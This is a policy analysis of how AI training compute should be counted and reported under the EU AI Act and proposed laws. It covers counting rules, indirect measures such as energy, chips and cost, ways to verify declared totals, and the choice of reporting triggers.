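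Under the EU guidelines, developers count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The total doesn't change if a company switches number formats, and the first method works without adjustment. But a run in 8-bit arithmetic may need only about half the chip time of a 16-bit run with the same total, so the FLOP figure is a less reliable guide to what a company spent.

### What belongs in the total

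The EU guidelines date from July 2025. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. (This applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the much lower threshold of 10^23, at which the Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose, developers count only the compute that directly changes the parameters.)

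Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry more about companies that organise their work to stay under a threshold. They propose seven principles:

1. Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out the compute behind resources that were already openly available.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
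4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a company cannot escape by exchanging one for the other.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The table compares the first three principles with the guidelines. Some entries are interpretations, because neither text covers every case by name.

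| Work | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and experiments | Leave out if they only taught people something | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Count |
| Public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out, unless the developer released it recently |
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count, except work that only reduces risk |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, but leave out the training of reward models | Count all of it |
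| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Count |
| Merged or reused models | Count the training of the originals | Count, unless the originals were openly available |
| Changes by another company | Separate rule, based on a third of the original's compute | Left open |

**Failed runs.** Suppose a developer abandons a run halfway, discards the parameters and starts again with better settings. The first attempt helped only through what the engineers learned, so under the guidelines its compute would probably not count toward the total. If the developer had restarted from saved parameters, the earlier compute would count.

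Casper and colleagues would also include the abandoned run, because a company could otherwise label much of its development as experiments. Their rule is harder to apply because research done in March may help four different models over the next year, and someone has to decide how much of its compute to count toward each. They acknowledge that some ambiguity is inevitable and rely on itemised reports to expose it.

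They would also count recomputation, in which chips repeat part of the forward pass because they lack the memory to store its results. This adds at most about a third to the arithmetic, making it 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The EU's decision to leave it out seems better on this point, because recomputation adds nothing to the model, and counting it would give the same model a higher total on chips with less memory.

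**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Generating this text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the experiment fails and the developer keeps nothing, it counts none of that compute. The distinction makes sense in principle, but a developer whose data generation went poorly would have a reason to call it a failed experiment.

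The guidelines don't count publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company could exploit this by publishing its own generated data before training on it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count any synthetic data the developer released in, say, the six months before it started work on the model. The Commission could adopt that exception without much difficulty.

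It is also unclear how to count the compute used to generate data with another company's closed model, because the buyer does not know how many active parameters the model has. The principles allow an estimate based on the market price of compute. Under a reporting duty, the buyer could instead report the number of tokens and name the supplier, and the regulator could ask the supplier for the parameter count.

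Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Heim and Koessler give three reasons for leaving it out of the compute count. First, scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute alone. Second, fine-tuning used little compute by comparison, 14 per cent of the pre-training amount in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Third, companies fine-tune the same model so often that they would have to keep recalculating the total.

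The second reason is weaker than it was, because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score for each attempt. The third is weaker when the duty to report falls on the original developer, which knows about its own runs. The lack of scaling laws is a good argument against using the combined total to predict capabilities, but a government can still collect the figures, and researchers would need them to find out whether a better scaling law exists.

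The compute used in reinforcement learning is easy to undercount, because much of it goes into generating solutions to train on. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to each problem and the developer trains only on the best one. For each token used in training, generating the solutions takes 10 × 2 = 20 FLOP per parameter and training takes 6. Reporting only the training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute, or a quarter if the developer trained on all ten solutions.

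The guidelines' annex doesn't list these attempts, but the guidelines' general rule and their treatment of synthetic data both suggest that developers should count them. The guidelines expressly exclude the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. Chips usually achieve much lower utilisation when generating text than when training on it, so a developer that calculates compute from chip-hours should do so separately for each stage.

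Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that only teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, because they fear that counting it would discourage safety work. They also want companies to justify the exemption in a way auditors can check, since companies may present other work as safety work. The EU has no such exemption for training, though it leaves out evaluations that do not improve the model. A rule that only requires reporting probably doesn't need the exemption, because a company is unlikely to skip safety training to keep a confidential figure slightly lower. Having no exemption would also save the regulator from arguing with companies about their motives.

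**Distillation.** In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a more capable teacher. *Scaling with Collapse* shows how much depends on the counting rule in the case of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The student's own training took 1.34×10^24 FLOP. The total rises to 2.46×10^24 with the teacher's forward passes and to 5.80×10^24 with the teacher's own training. (These figures evidently assume that the teacher was Google's 27-billion-parameter model of the same series.)

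The widest count is more than four times the narrowest. Casper and colleagues favour the widest, to close the teacher-and-student loophole that Harned described. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the teacher, but the final version leaves out the teacher's training. The teacher's forward passes apparently still count, at least when they produce private data, so the EU's figure for Gemma would be the middle count.

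Adding a teacher model's compute to its student's total can also count the same work twice. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, whose cost did not appear in the widely quoted budget of $6 million. But the public version of R1 started from V3's base model, so a regulator that added R1's full total to V3's would count V3's pre-training twice. The regulator can avoid this by giving each run an identifier and counting each run only once.

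**Merged models.** A developer can combine the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. Under the guidelines, the merged model's total includes the training compute of all the originals. If a start-up merged two open models that had each taken 6×10^24 FLOP to train, the total would be 1.2×10^25 FLOP, although the start-up had used almost no compute itself. Under the second principle, the start-up would leave out the compute of both originals. This is one of the few cases in which the EU's rule is stricter.

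### When another company changes the model

Any further training a developer does on its own model adds to the same compute total, even after release. A model below the EU's threshold when it went on sale can therefore pass it a year later, and the guidelines tell developers to keep monitoring for this.

A company that modifies another company's model usually takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

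A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed figure instead. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3×10^24. Oddly, a company that knows Llama took 3.8×10^25 FLOP can therefore use almost four times as much compute before the duties apply as one that does not.

The rule also does not expressly require adding up modifications by different companies. Three firms could each, in turn, add 30 per cent of the original model's training compute without passing the limit, although the last version would have had almost twice the original's compute. It is also unclear how the rule fits with the one for merged models. The start-up in the last example might avoid the duties because it had added so little compute, even though its model's total was above 10^25.

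Casper and colleagues leave the question open, but they note that modest further training can substantially change what a capable model can do. They mention California's failed SB 1047, which had a second threshold for work on models that were already covered. A reporting law could also set a fixed threshold. Any company that used more than, say, 10^24 FLOP to modify a model would name the original and report how much compute it had added, without taking on the original developer's other duties.

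### One model on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a company sells a dense model with 100 billion parameters in Europe. It has also trained a teacher with 300 billion parameters, which it keeps for its own use. The teacher wrote 2 trillion tokens of private text, and the company used the best of them to train the smaller model. (All the figures are invented.)

| Item | Calculation | FLOP | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
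|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion | 7.2×10^24 | Count | Count |
| Text written by the teacher | 2 × 300 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2×10^24 | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | From chip-hours | 0.4×10^24 | Count | Count |
| Abandoned first run | From chip-hours | 1.0×10^24 | Leave out | Count |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 18×10^24 | Leave out | Count |
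| **Total** | | | **8.8×10^24** | **2.8×10^25** |

At a threshold of 10^25, the model is exempt under the EU's rule but covered under the other. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would give an even lower figure of 7.2×10^24.

There are reasonable arguments for both rules. The EU's rule counts only the compute that shaped a model directly, and if the company sold the teacher in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission about the teacher separately. The wider rule covers companies that keep the teacher for themselves, as this one does. But it would also cover a small, harmless student of the same teacher, and if the company made five students, the rule would count the teacher's 1.8×10^25 operations towards each of them.

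The EU's tolerance for error adds further doubt, because a developer may use any method it believes to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. If a developer reports 8.8×10^24, the true total could be as high as 1.14×10^25, which is above the threshold. The true total could also exceed the threshold for any other honest estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 10^25.

A margin of this size is sensible for a forecast, since the guidelines expect developers to make their first estimate before pre-training begins. After the run, the developer knows how many tokens the model processed and how long the chips ran, so a law could reasonably require the final figure to be accurate to within 10 per cent. The law should also require reports on runs somewhat below any threshold that triggers other duties, so that the regulator, not the company, decides the close cases.

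A reporting law can require the company to file the five items separately. The regulator can then calculate either total, and negotiators who later agree on a third rule can apply it to the same items. Nobody could work out the other total from a single figure of 8.8×10^24.

### What the form should contain

The EU guidelines already fill a gap in the AI Act's text on notification by calling for the compute estimate that triggered the notification, to two significant figures, with a description of the method. This is a good start, but the estimate often predates training and combines all the stages.

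Casper and colleagues propose that developers list each activity separately and, for each one, describe its purpose, show the calculation, justify any estimates or exemptions, and give the final compute and cost. A form that covers only compute can be shorter. The table shows one line of such a form, filled in for the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Field | Entry for Llama 3.1 405B | Purpose |
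|---|---|---|
| Run identifier, and any parent or teacher models | New run, no parent | Avoids counting a run twice |
| Stage | Pre-training | Allows different boundary rules |
| Planned or final figure, with dates | Final | Separates forecasts from results |
| Parameters, total and active | 405 billion for both | Needed for the first method |
| Tokens processed, including repeats | 15.6 trillion | Needed for the first method |
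| Length of passages | 8,192 tokens, longer near the end | Shows how much attention adds |
| Chip model and chip-hours | H100, 30.84 million | Needed for the second method |
| Number format and peak speed | 16-bit, 989 trillion FLOP/s | Prevents errors of a factor of two |
| Total and method | 3.8×10^25 FLOP, from the model | The reported figure |
| Likely error and its main source | About 10 per cent, attention | Shows how far to trust the total |

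The company would fill in one such line for each stage and each model that contributed. Lines for synthetic data and reinforcement learning need two more entries: the number of tokens the model generated and the number the company trained on. For an abandoned run, the chip-hours and a rough total are enough. Experiments are too numerous to list, so the company could give a single quarterly total for all of them without dividing it among models.

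The form should not ask for utilisation. The regulator can calculate it from the other fields, and a developer that had to enter it might adjust the figure to make the two methods agree. The form should state the units, so that nobody enters a figure in millions of hours where thousands are expected. Verifiers of the ship reports missed comparable errors.

A developer might object that parameter and token counts reveal more than the total does, because a rival could use them to infer how the company divides its compute between a larger model and more data. If a legislature finds this persuasive, it could let companies file only the total and the chip-hours and keep the other entries for inspection. The regulator could still calculate the implied utilisation, but it could not check the developer's arithmetic without a visit.

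Each report should also state which edition of the counting rules the developer used. If a later edition included teacher models in the total, the regulator could recalculate earlier totals from the separate lines without asking companies to reconstruct old runs.

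## Energy, hardware and cost as indirect measures

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists criteria for the European Commission to consider when it designates a systemic-risk model on its own initiative. One criterion is training compute, which the Commission may take from a FLOP count or infer from a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. The number of parameters and the size of the dataset are separate criteria. The Act also has an automatic presumption, but according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, it applies only when training compute "measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10^25. If the Commission had only a developer's electricity bill, it could not rely on the presumption, but it could cite the bill as a reason to designate the model.

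The annex sensibly asks for a combination. Duration alone doesn't distinguish a 90-day run on 1,000 chips from one on 100,000 chips, which could use a hundred times as much compute. Every indirect measure, meaning a quantity that an authority collects in place of training compute, has a similar limitation. But companies other than the developer often hold these figures, so an authority can use them to check what the developer reports.

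### Energy

Data centre operators meter their electricity, and utilities keep their own records, so a site's total energy use is easy to collect. The energy used by a single training run is harder to establish, because someone must divide the total among everyone who used the site. A developer that rents its chips may not have the figure. Gas importers had a similar problem getting methane data from their producers.

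Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts (MW) for 90 days, or 216 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in total. If it uses H100-class chips, each of them needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. At 35 per cent utilisation:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,400 chips

71,400 × 7.78 million seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 1.9×10^26 FLOP

Each assumption could reasonably be higher or lower. The chip has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how that research organisation fills gaps in its data on AI clusters, multiplies the rating by 1.82 for other equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and similar overheads, which gives 1.45 kW per chip. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI, based largely on newer Nvidia servers, gives a combined multiplier of 2.44, or 1.7 kW per chip.

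The low figure of 1.2 kW starts from a measurement. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that a server with eight H100s drew at most about 8.4 kW during training, although the manufacturer rated it at 10.2 kW. Dividing by eight and adding 14 per cent for cooling gives 1.2 kW. (This leaves out the network between servers, so it is probably a little low.)

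A utilisation range of 30 to 45 per cent covers the published figures for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 with some margin. Outsiders seldom know what share of the site one run uses, so the figure for that share is a guess.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.7 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Number of chips | 58,800 | 71,400 | 83,300 |
| Utilisation | 30 per cent | 35 per cent | 45 per cent |
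| Share used for one run | 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Training compute | 2.7×10^25 FLOP | 1.9×10^26 FLOP | 2.9×10^26 FLOP |

The highest estimate is almost eleven times the lowest, and the two fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold. Most of the range comes from the share used for one run, which accounts for a factor of five, while power and utilisation together account for a factor of about two. A more accurate electricity meter would therefore help the authority less than a record of who used the chips.

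The authority would be even less certain if it did not know the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of power for its IT equipment, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. For a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei's own chips, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch expects newer chips to raise the Omaha figure to almost 2,300 per megawatt by late 2028. These estimates rely partly on assumptions about chip efficiency, but the differences are large enough to matter. Epoch also assumes that performance per watt improves by 26 per cent a year. At that rate, a fixed energy threshold would allow twice as much compute after three years.

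Honest companies could report very different energy figures for the same run. In Epoch's breakdown, the chips account for only about 41 per cent of a site's power at peak. For the example above, a developer that measured at the chips would report about 89 GWh, and one that used the site's main meter would report 216 GWh. Differences in cooling between sites also affect the figures. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google's data centres used 1.09 units of energy in 2025 for every unit that reached the IT equipment, while a survey of large data centres found an average of 1.44. The same run would take about a third more energy at the average surveyed site than at Google's.

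Training settings also affect energy use. In the measurements of the H100 server, training the same image classifier took a quarter as much energy with batches of 4,096 images as with batches of 512, presumably because larger batches kept the chips busier.

The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, and the AI Office can demand the documentation, as White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* explains. But *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that a developer that does not know the energy figure may base it on the computational resources used. An energy figure estimated this way is the compute figure multiplied by an assumption, so it cannot be used to check the compute figure.

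Some developers may not have to give even an estimate. In October 2025, the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained that the Commission's code of practice breached the Act by exempting developers with missing energy data (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the point (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). A reporting form should at least make companies mark each energy figure as metered or calculated.

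### Chips and clusters

The owner of a data centre knows how many chips it has installed, the manufacturer knows how many it sold, and customs officials may know how many entered the country. Owners could report the number installed every year at little cost, using the inventories they keep for accounting and insurance. This number indicates how much training a company could do, but it can overstate how much the company does, because some chips may be idle and many are used to serve customers instead of training models.

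Chip counts depend on which unit is counted. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and a GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 processors. Epoch says that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 processors. A company that counted superchips would report half as many chips as one that counted processors for the same hardware. Sales records also include chips that have not yet been installed, and Epoch assumes a delay of about three months between sale and installation.

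Chip-hours are more informative than a count of chips because they include how long a company used them. A developer that rents chips can find this figure on its invoices, and one that owns them can get it from its job-scheduling software. Converting chip-hours to FLOP still requires the chip type and utilisation, but chip-hours relate to a particular training run, unlike a site's electricity use.

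Cluster capacity, the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, limits how much computation a cluster could have done in a given period. A cluster at the 10^20 FLOP/s reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order could perform 2.7×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. But the stated capacity depends on which peak speed the owner uses. The highest figure in Nvidia's data sheets for the H100 is about four times the 16-bit peak, so two owners of identical clusters could report very different capacities, both based on Nvidia's figures. The law should specify which peak speed to use.

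It is also hard to say where a cluster ends. Two buildings on one campus may work as a single cluster, and developers can now spread training across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. A company should therefore report its total capacity as well as its largest clusters.

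### Cost

Finance departments and cloud companies hold cost figures, and auditors already check company accounts. But accounts rarely show the cost of one model, so a developer would have to divide its spending on chips, staff and data among several projects. Cost figures therefore take more work to collect than chip-hours, which engineers record anyway.

Accounting choices can considerably change the reported cost of a training run. Epoch estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $2.6 billion for a 100 MW site. A company that spreads this cost over four years would attribute about $160 million to a 90-day run that uses the whole site. Spreading it over six years would reduce the figure to about $107 million. The compute is the same in both cases, and an auditor could accept either figure. Rental prices also vary, and Epoch assumes that large buyers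 get a 15 per cent discount on hardware.

Cost also includes expenses unrelated to compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of training data. Paying people to write examples by hand is expensive but uses no training compute, while generating examples with a model is cheap but uses a lot of it. A developer's choice between the two can therefore change the ratio of cost to compute.

Like an energy estimate, a cost figure may have been calculated from a compute figure. DeepSeek arrived at the well-known budget of just under $6 million for V3 by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the budget is not independent evidence of the chip-hours.

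Cost is still the better figure in one case, when a developer buys text from another company's closed model. The developer may not know how much compute the supplier used, but it has an invoice, and Casper and colleagues note that such costs are "unambiguous and auditable".

### Parameters and data size

Usually only the developer knows both a model's parameter count and how much data it was trained on. If the developer releases the parameters, anyone can count them, but outsiders still can't count the training data. Both numbers take almost no effort to collect, and together they are enough for a rough FLOP count, so of the indirect measures they come closest to a direct one.

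Neither parameter count nor the number of training tokens is much use alone as a measure of training compute. In the examples in the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), a language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.3×10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took only 7.5×10^22 FLOP. A law that used parameter count alone would have ranked the second model above the first, although it took less compute to train.

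Even together, the two numbers don't account for repeated use of the data, synthetic data that the developer discarded, or most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Dataset sizes are also hard to compare between companies because each splits text into tokens differently. The same encyclopaedia could be 4 billion tokens for one model and 5 billion for another.

### Data that governments and researchers already collect

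The EU has collected energy data from data centres since 2024. Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report figures such as electricity consumption, water use and waste heat to a European database every year, and the public sees only aggregates. The threshold is low enough to cover any commercial site capable of a large training run. But operators do not appear to have to report how many AI chips a site has or which developers use them, so the database could not distinguish electricity used to train models from electricity used for other work, such as file storage.

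The Commission could add a question about AI chips when it revises the reporting rules. It is also paying for a separate study of how to measure AI models' energy use, with a possible energy label in mind. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission considers data on computational resources, electricity and hardware necessary for a complete picture. A standard rule for dividing a site's energy among models would also help compute reporting by removing one of the largest uncertainties.

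American data collection is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, began voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy sources, electricity consumption and servers of at least one data centre. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced in April that the agency intended to make a survey compulsory. The EIA told Warren in a letter that it planned more pilots in at least three other states first. It also wanted data on electricity generated at the data centres, because a utility's records would not include power from a site's own gas turbines.

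Congress could give such a survey a firmer basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes the Clean Cloud Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would authorise two federal agencies to collect annual electricity figures from data centres. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for mandatory, standardised reports to the energy statistics agency. It notes that published estimates of the energy used by one language model query ranged from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours because researchers had too little original data.

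Outsiders can learn a lot about AI data centres without any report. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, permits and satellite images. An AI data centre has rows of cooling equipment and backup generators outside, and usually a substation nearby. Epoch uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that its power and number of chips. Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building at Google's Omaha site and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit.

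The method does not always work that well. When Epoch mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for the building. The method also works less well on standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch's further analysis suggests that four out of five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

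As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Smaller sites are the most likely to be missing. Epoch publishes its method but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, does not explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images. An authority that wanted to use such estimates as evidence would need to be able to reproduce them.

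The main limitation of satellite images is that they do not show who uses a building. Epoch says the arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret. Use of the site was also the most uncertain figure in the energy example. Satellite images are therefore better for finding a large unreported site than for checking the compute of a reported run.

### Checking a declared total

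An authority can check a developer's report against records from companies that have no particular reason to support it. If a developer declares a run of 30 million chip-hours, the cloud company's invoices should show at least that many. The cloud company cannot have sold more chip-hours than its chips could provide, and the number of chips should roughly match its purchases and electricity bill. No single comparison proves the declared total, but a developer could hide half a run only if several companies' records contained matching errors.

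Cloud companies already have most of the data needed to estimate training compute. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they record chip types, chip-hours, network use and power for billing and fraud detection. But each company has data only on its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud invoices. For those sites, the authority would have to rely more on purchase records, electricity use and inspections.

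Records of this kind can also show whether a site had enough spare capacity for an undeclared run. The example site has about 71,400 chips, which provide 154 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 80 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for more than half of the site's chip-hours, too few remain for an undeclared run of that size. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 8 million, so the operator would have to account for about 95 per cent to rule it out.

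An electricity bill is too imprecise for the second task. Depending on the power per chip, the example site could have from 58,800 to 83,300 chips. That uncertainty is larger than the 5 per cent that a hidden run would need, so someone has to count the chips. The task is also harder when a company has many sites. If 1 per cent of chip-hours were unexplained at each of ten such sites, the total would be enough for a run of almost 2×10^25 FLOP.

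Scher and Thiergart describe this approach for international agreements and add that a verifier could repeat parts of the declared work to confirm the records. The verifier would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trust, which would be excessive for a domestic reporting law. An auditor could instead choose a few runs at random and trace each one from the job scheduler through the invoices to the reported figure. The developer should not know in advance which runs the auditor will choose.

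Cloud companies could also report independently. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before a large run and the cloud company confirms the notice before providing the chips. This lets the cloud company stop a run, which is closer to licensing than to reporting. A lighter version would let the run proceed and require the cloud company to send its own notice. In a proposal Ansari describes, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

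Employees are another source of evidence, since an engineer who worked on an undeclared run knows things that electricity bills don't show. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for many kinds of claim. California's SB 53 already requires a channel for whistleblowers. A compute reporting law should protect people who reveal that a report is false, including contractors and data-centre staff, and should override confidentiality agreements that would stop them. However, a whistleblower may know only part of a project, and an authority can't rely on one coming forward.

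### What one jurisdiction can check alone

A government can inspect data centres on its territory, demand records from the utilities that supply them, and check how many chips passed through customs. It can also require foreign developers to hand over invoices and job records from abroad as a condition of access to its market. A large jurisdiction such as the EU can therefore obtain most of the documents needed for a first check.

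Confirming that those documents are genuine is difficult. If a developer trained its model in Texas, European officials cannot enter the site or question the electricity company without American cooperation. They could require a report from an independent auditor as a condition of selling the model in Europe, but the auditor would depend on the developer for access. California has a milder version of the same problem when a local company trains in another state.

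Chip sales are also difficult to trace from one country. The UN board says the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia, which designs many of them, is in California. Their records could show roughly how many chips exist and who bought them first, but a European authority could get the full records only with the companies' consent or another government's help. Without them, it could use public estimates such as the database of AI chip imports in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data.

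Satellite images of a foreign site require no permission. Epoch's report on the Huawei site, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, estimated that the site had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Finding out what a foreign site does with its chips is much harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like the identity checks that banks run on customers. Those checks work only where cloud companies have to perform them.

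A jurisdiction acting alone can check domestic capacity well, foreign developers' paperwork moderately well, and physical activity abroad hardly at all. This is enough to detect most careless errors, but a determined company with sites in several countries would be much harder to catch, and a hostile government would be harder still.

### Hardware-based verification

Researchers have proposed checks that rely less on anyone's honesty, such as chips that count their own operations. Ansari reviews 20 hardware-level mechanisms, rates each by how close it is to practical use, and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed.

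Billing records and site-level power monitoring are available now. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough to detect large-scale activity but not to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and found no published rate of false alarms. Software that classifies jobs from their power and network use is also available where companies cooperate, and has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. If 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs involve AI training and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind, it would correctly identify 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. No one has systematically tested the software against users who try to disguise their work.

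Identity checks on cloud customers could follow fairly soon, since they depend more on coordination between companies than on new technology. The UN board also mentions adding tamper-detecting power meters to existing hardware. Such a meter could prove how much energy a chip used, but not what the chip calculated.

Counting operations on the chip itself would be the most direct check. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and users can access them through the chip's firmware. They might help an authority that deals with cooperative companies, but tamper-resistant counters still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If work began in January 2027, such counters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

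Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that would monitor an AI chip. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Among the experts consulted by the UN board, some expected large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought useful checks between states were impossible. A reporting law should therefore work without this hardware. It could still require companies to keep the readings of existing counters, which would cost little and give researchers real data.

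### Choosing a measure for each purpose

| Measure | First report | Cross-check | Later international total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, by stage | Yes, as the main figure | This is the figure to check | Only with common counting rules |
| Chip-hours and chip type | Yes, for each run | Best check, especially against invoices | Too detailed to exchange |
| Chip numbers and cluster capacity | Yes, once a year from owners | Sets a ceiling on all training | Best starting point |
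| Energy | Leave to existing energy surveys | Useful for sites, too rough for single runs | Supports the capacity figures |
| Cost | No | Only where compute is unknown, as with purchased data | No, prices and accounting differ too much |
| Parameters and tokens | Yes, but confidential | Check the developer's arithmetic | No, too sensitive |

The first report should use training compute because developers already calculate it and no other measure is as close to the quantity the law concerns. Energy would be a harder place to start, even though some governments already collect data on it. The authority would spend its first years learning how cooling systems affect the figures, and it would still have to ask developers how much of each site's energy went to training.

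The choice of measure for an international total is more debatable. Chip capacity has the same weakness as deadweight in the IMO's original system, since it measures what the equipment could do rather than what it did. A country with many chips that serve customers would look like one that trains very large models. But governments would find capacity easier to agree on, because they would not first have to decide whether a failed run or a teacher model counts. They could also compare the sum of their national figures with manufacturers' chip sales, whereas no comparable outside figure exists for the world's training compute.

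## Deciding who must report

A reporting law needs a trigger, which is the test for whether a company must file. Most existing laws use the compute of a single training run, and some add a test of company size. A legislature could also use a company's total computing power. A badly chosen trigger does less damage in a reporting law than in a licensing law, since a company that files unnecessarily loses a few hours on a form. But if the trigger leaves out a company that matters, the regulator has no data that would reveal the mistake. Ziosi includes the choice of which companies must report among the early decisions that will affect how California handles AI risk for years.

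### Three kinds of trigger

Compute per run is the easiest test to apply in advance, because developers plan it before training starts. But drafters must define the unit carefully. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, explains FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", which measures speed rather than the total number of operations in a run.

A per-run threshold does not account for how many runs a company makes. At 35 per cent utilisation, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 1.1×10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for more than a hundred runs of 10^25. Each run would use only a tenth of a 10^26 threshold, so the company could make such runs all year without having to report.

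Tests of company size protect small firms, and those based on revenue or spending use figures that accountants already calculate. But a revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, so it works better alongside a test of research spending. Both should count only AI business, or a supermarket chain that trains one model would have to report because of its grocery sales. Staff numbers are a weaker test. A proposed ballot initiative, published by the California Attorney General as *AI Worker Protection*, would cover only companies that do their frontier research mainly in California or have at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. A company could fall below 100 by moving staff out of the state, and it may not need that many if AI systems take over more of the research.

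Laws can combine compute and revenue tests. Lawfare notes that most of SB 53's reporting duties apply only to companies above its $500 million revenue threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that such thresholds encourage companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the revenue test. A law can make the revenue test harder to avoid by counting the combined revenue of affiliated companies, as SB 53 does.

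The third option, total computing power, would cover the company with a hundred medium-sized runs. A legislature might set the threshold at about 9,200 H100s, which can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year at 35 per cent utilisation. The drawback of this option is that companies also use the same chips for work unrelated to developing AI models.

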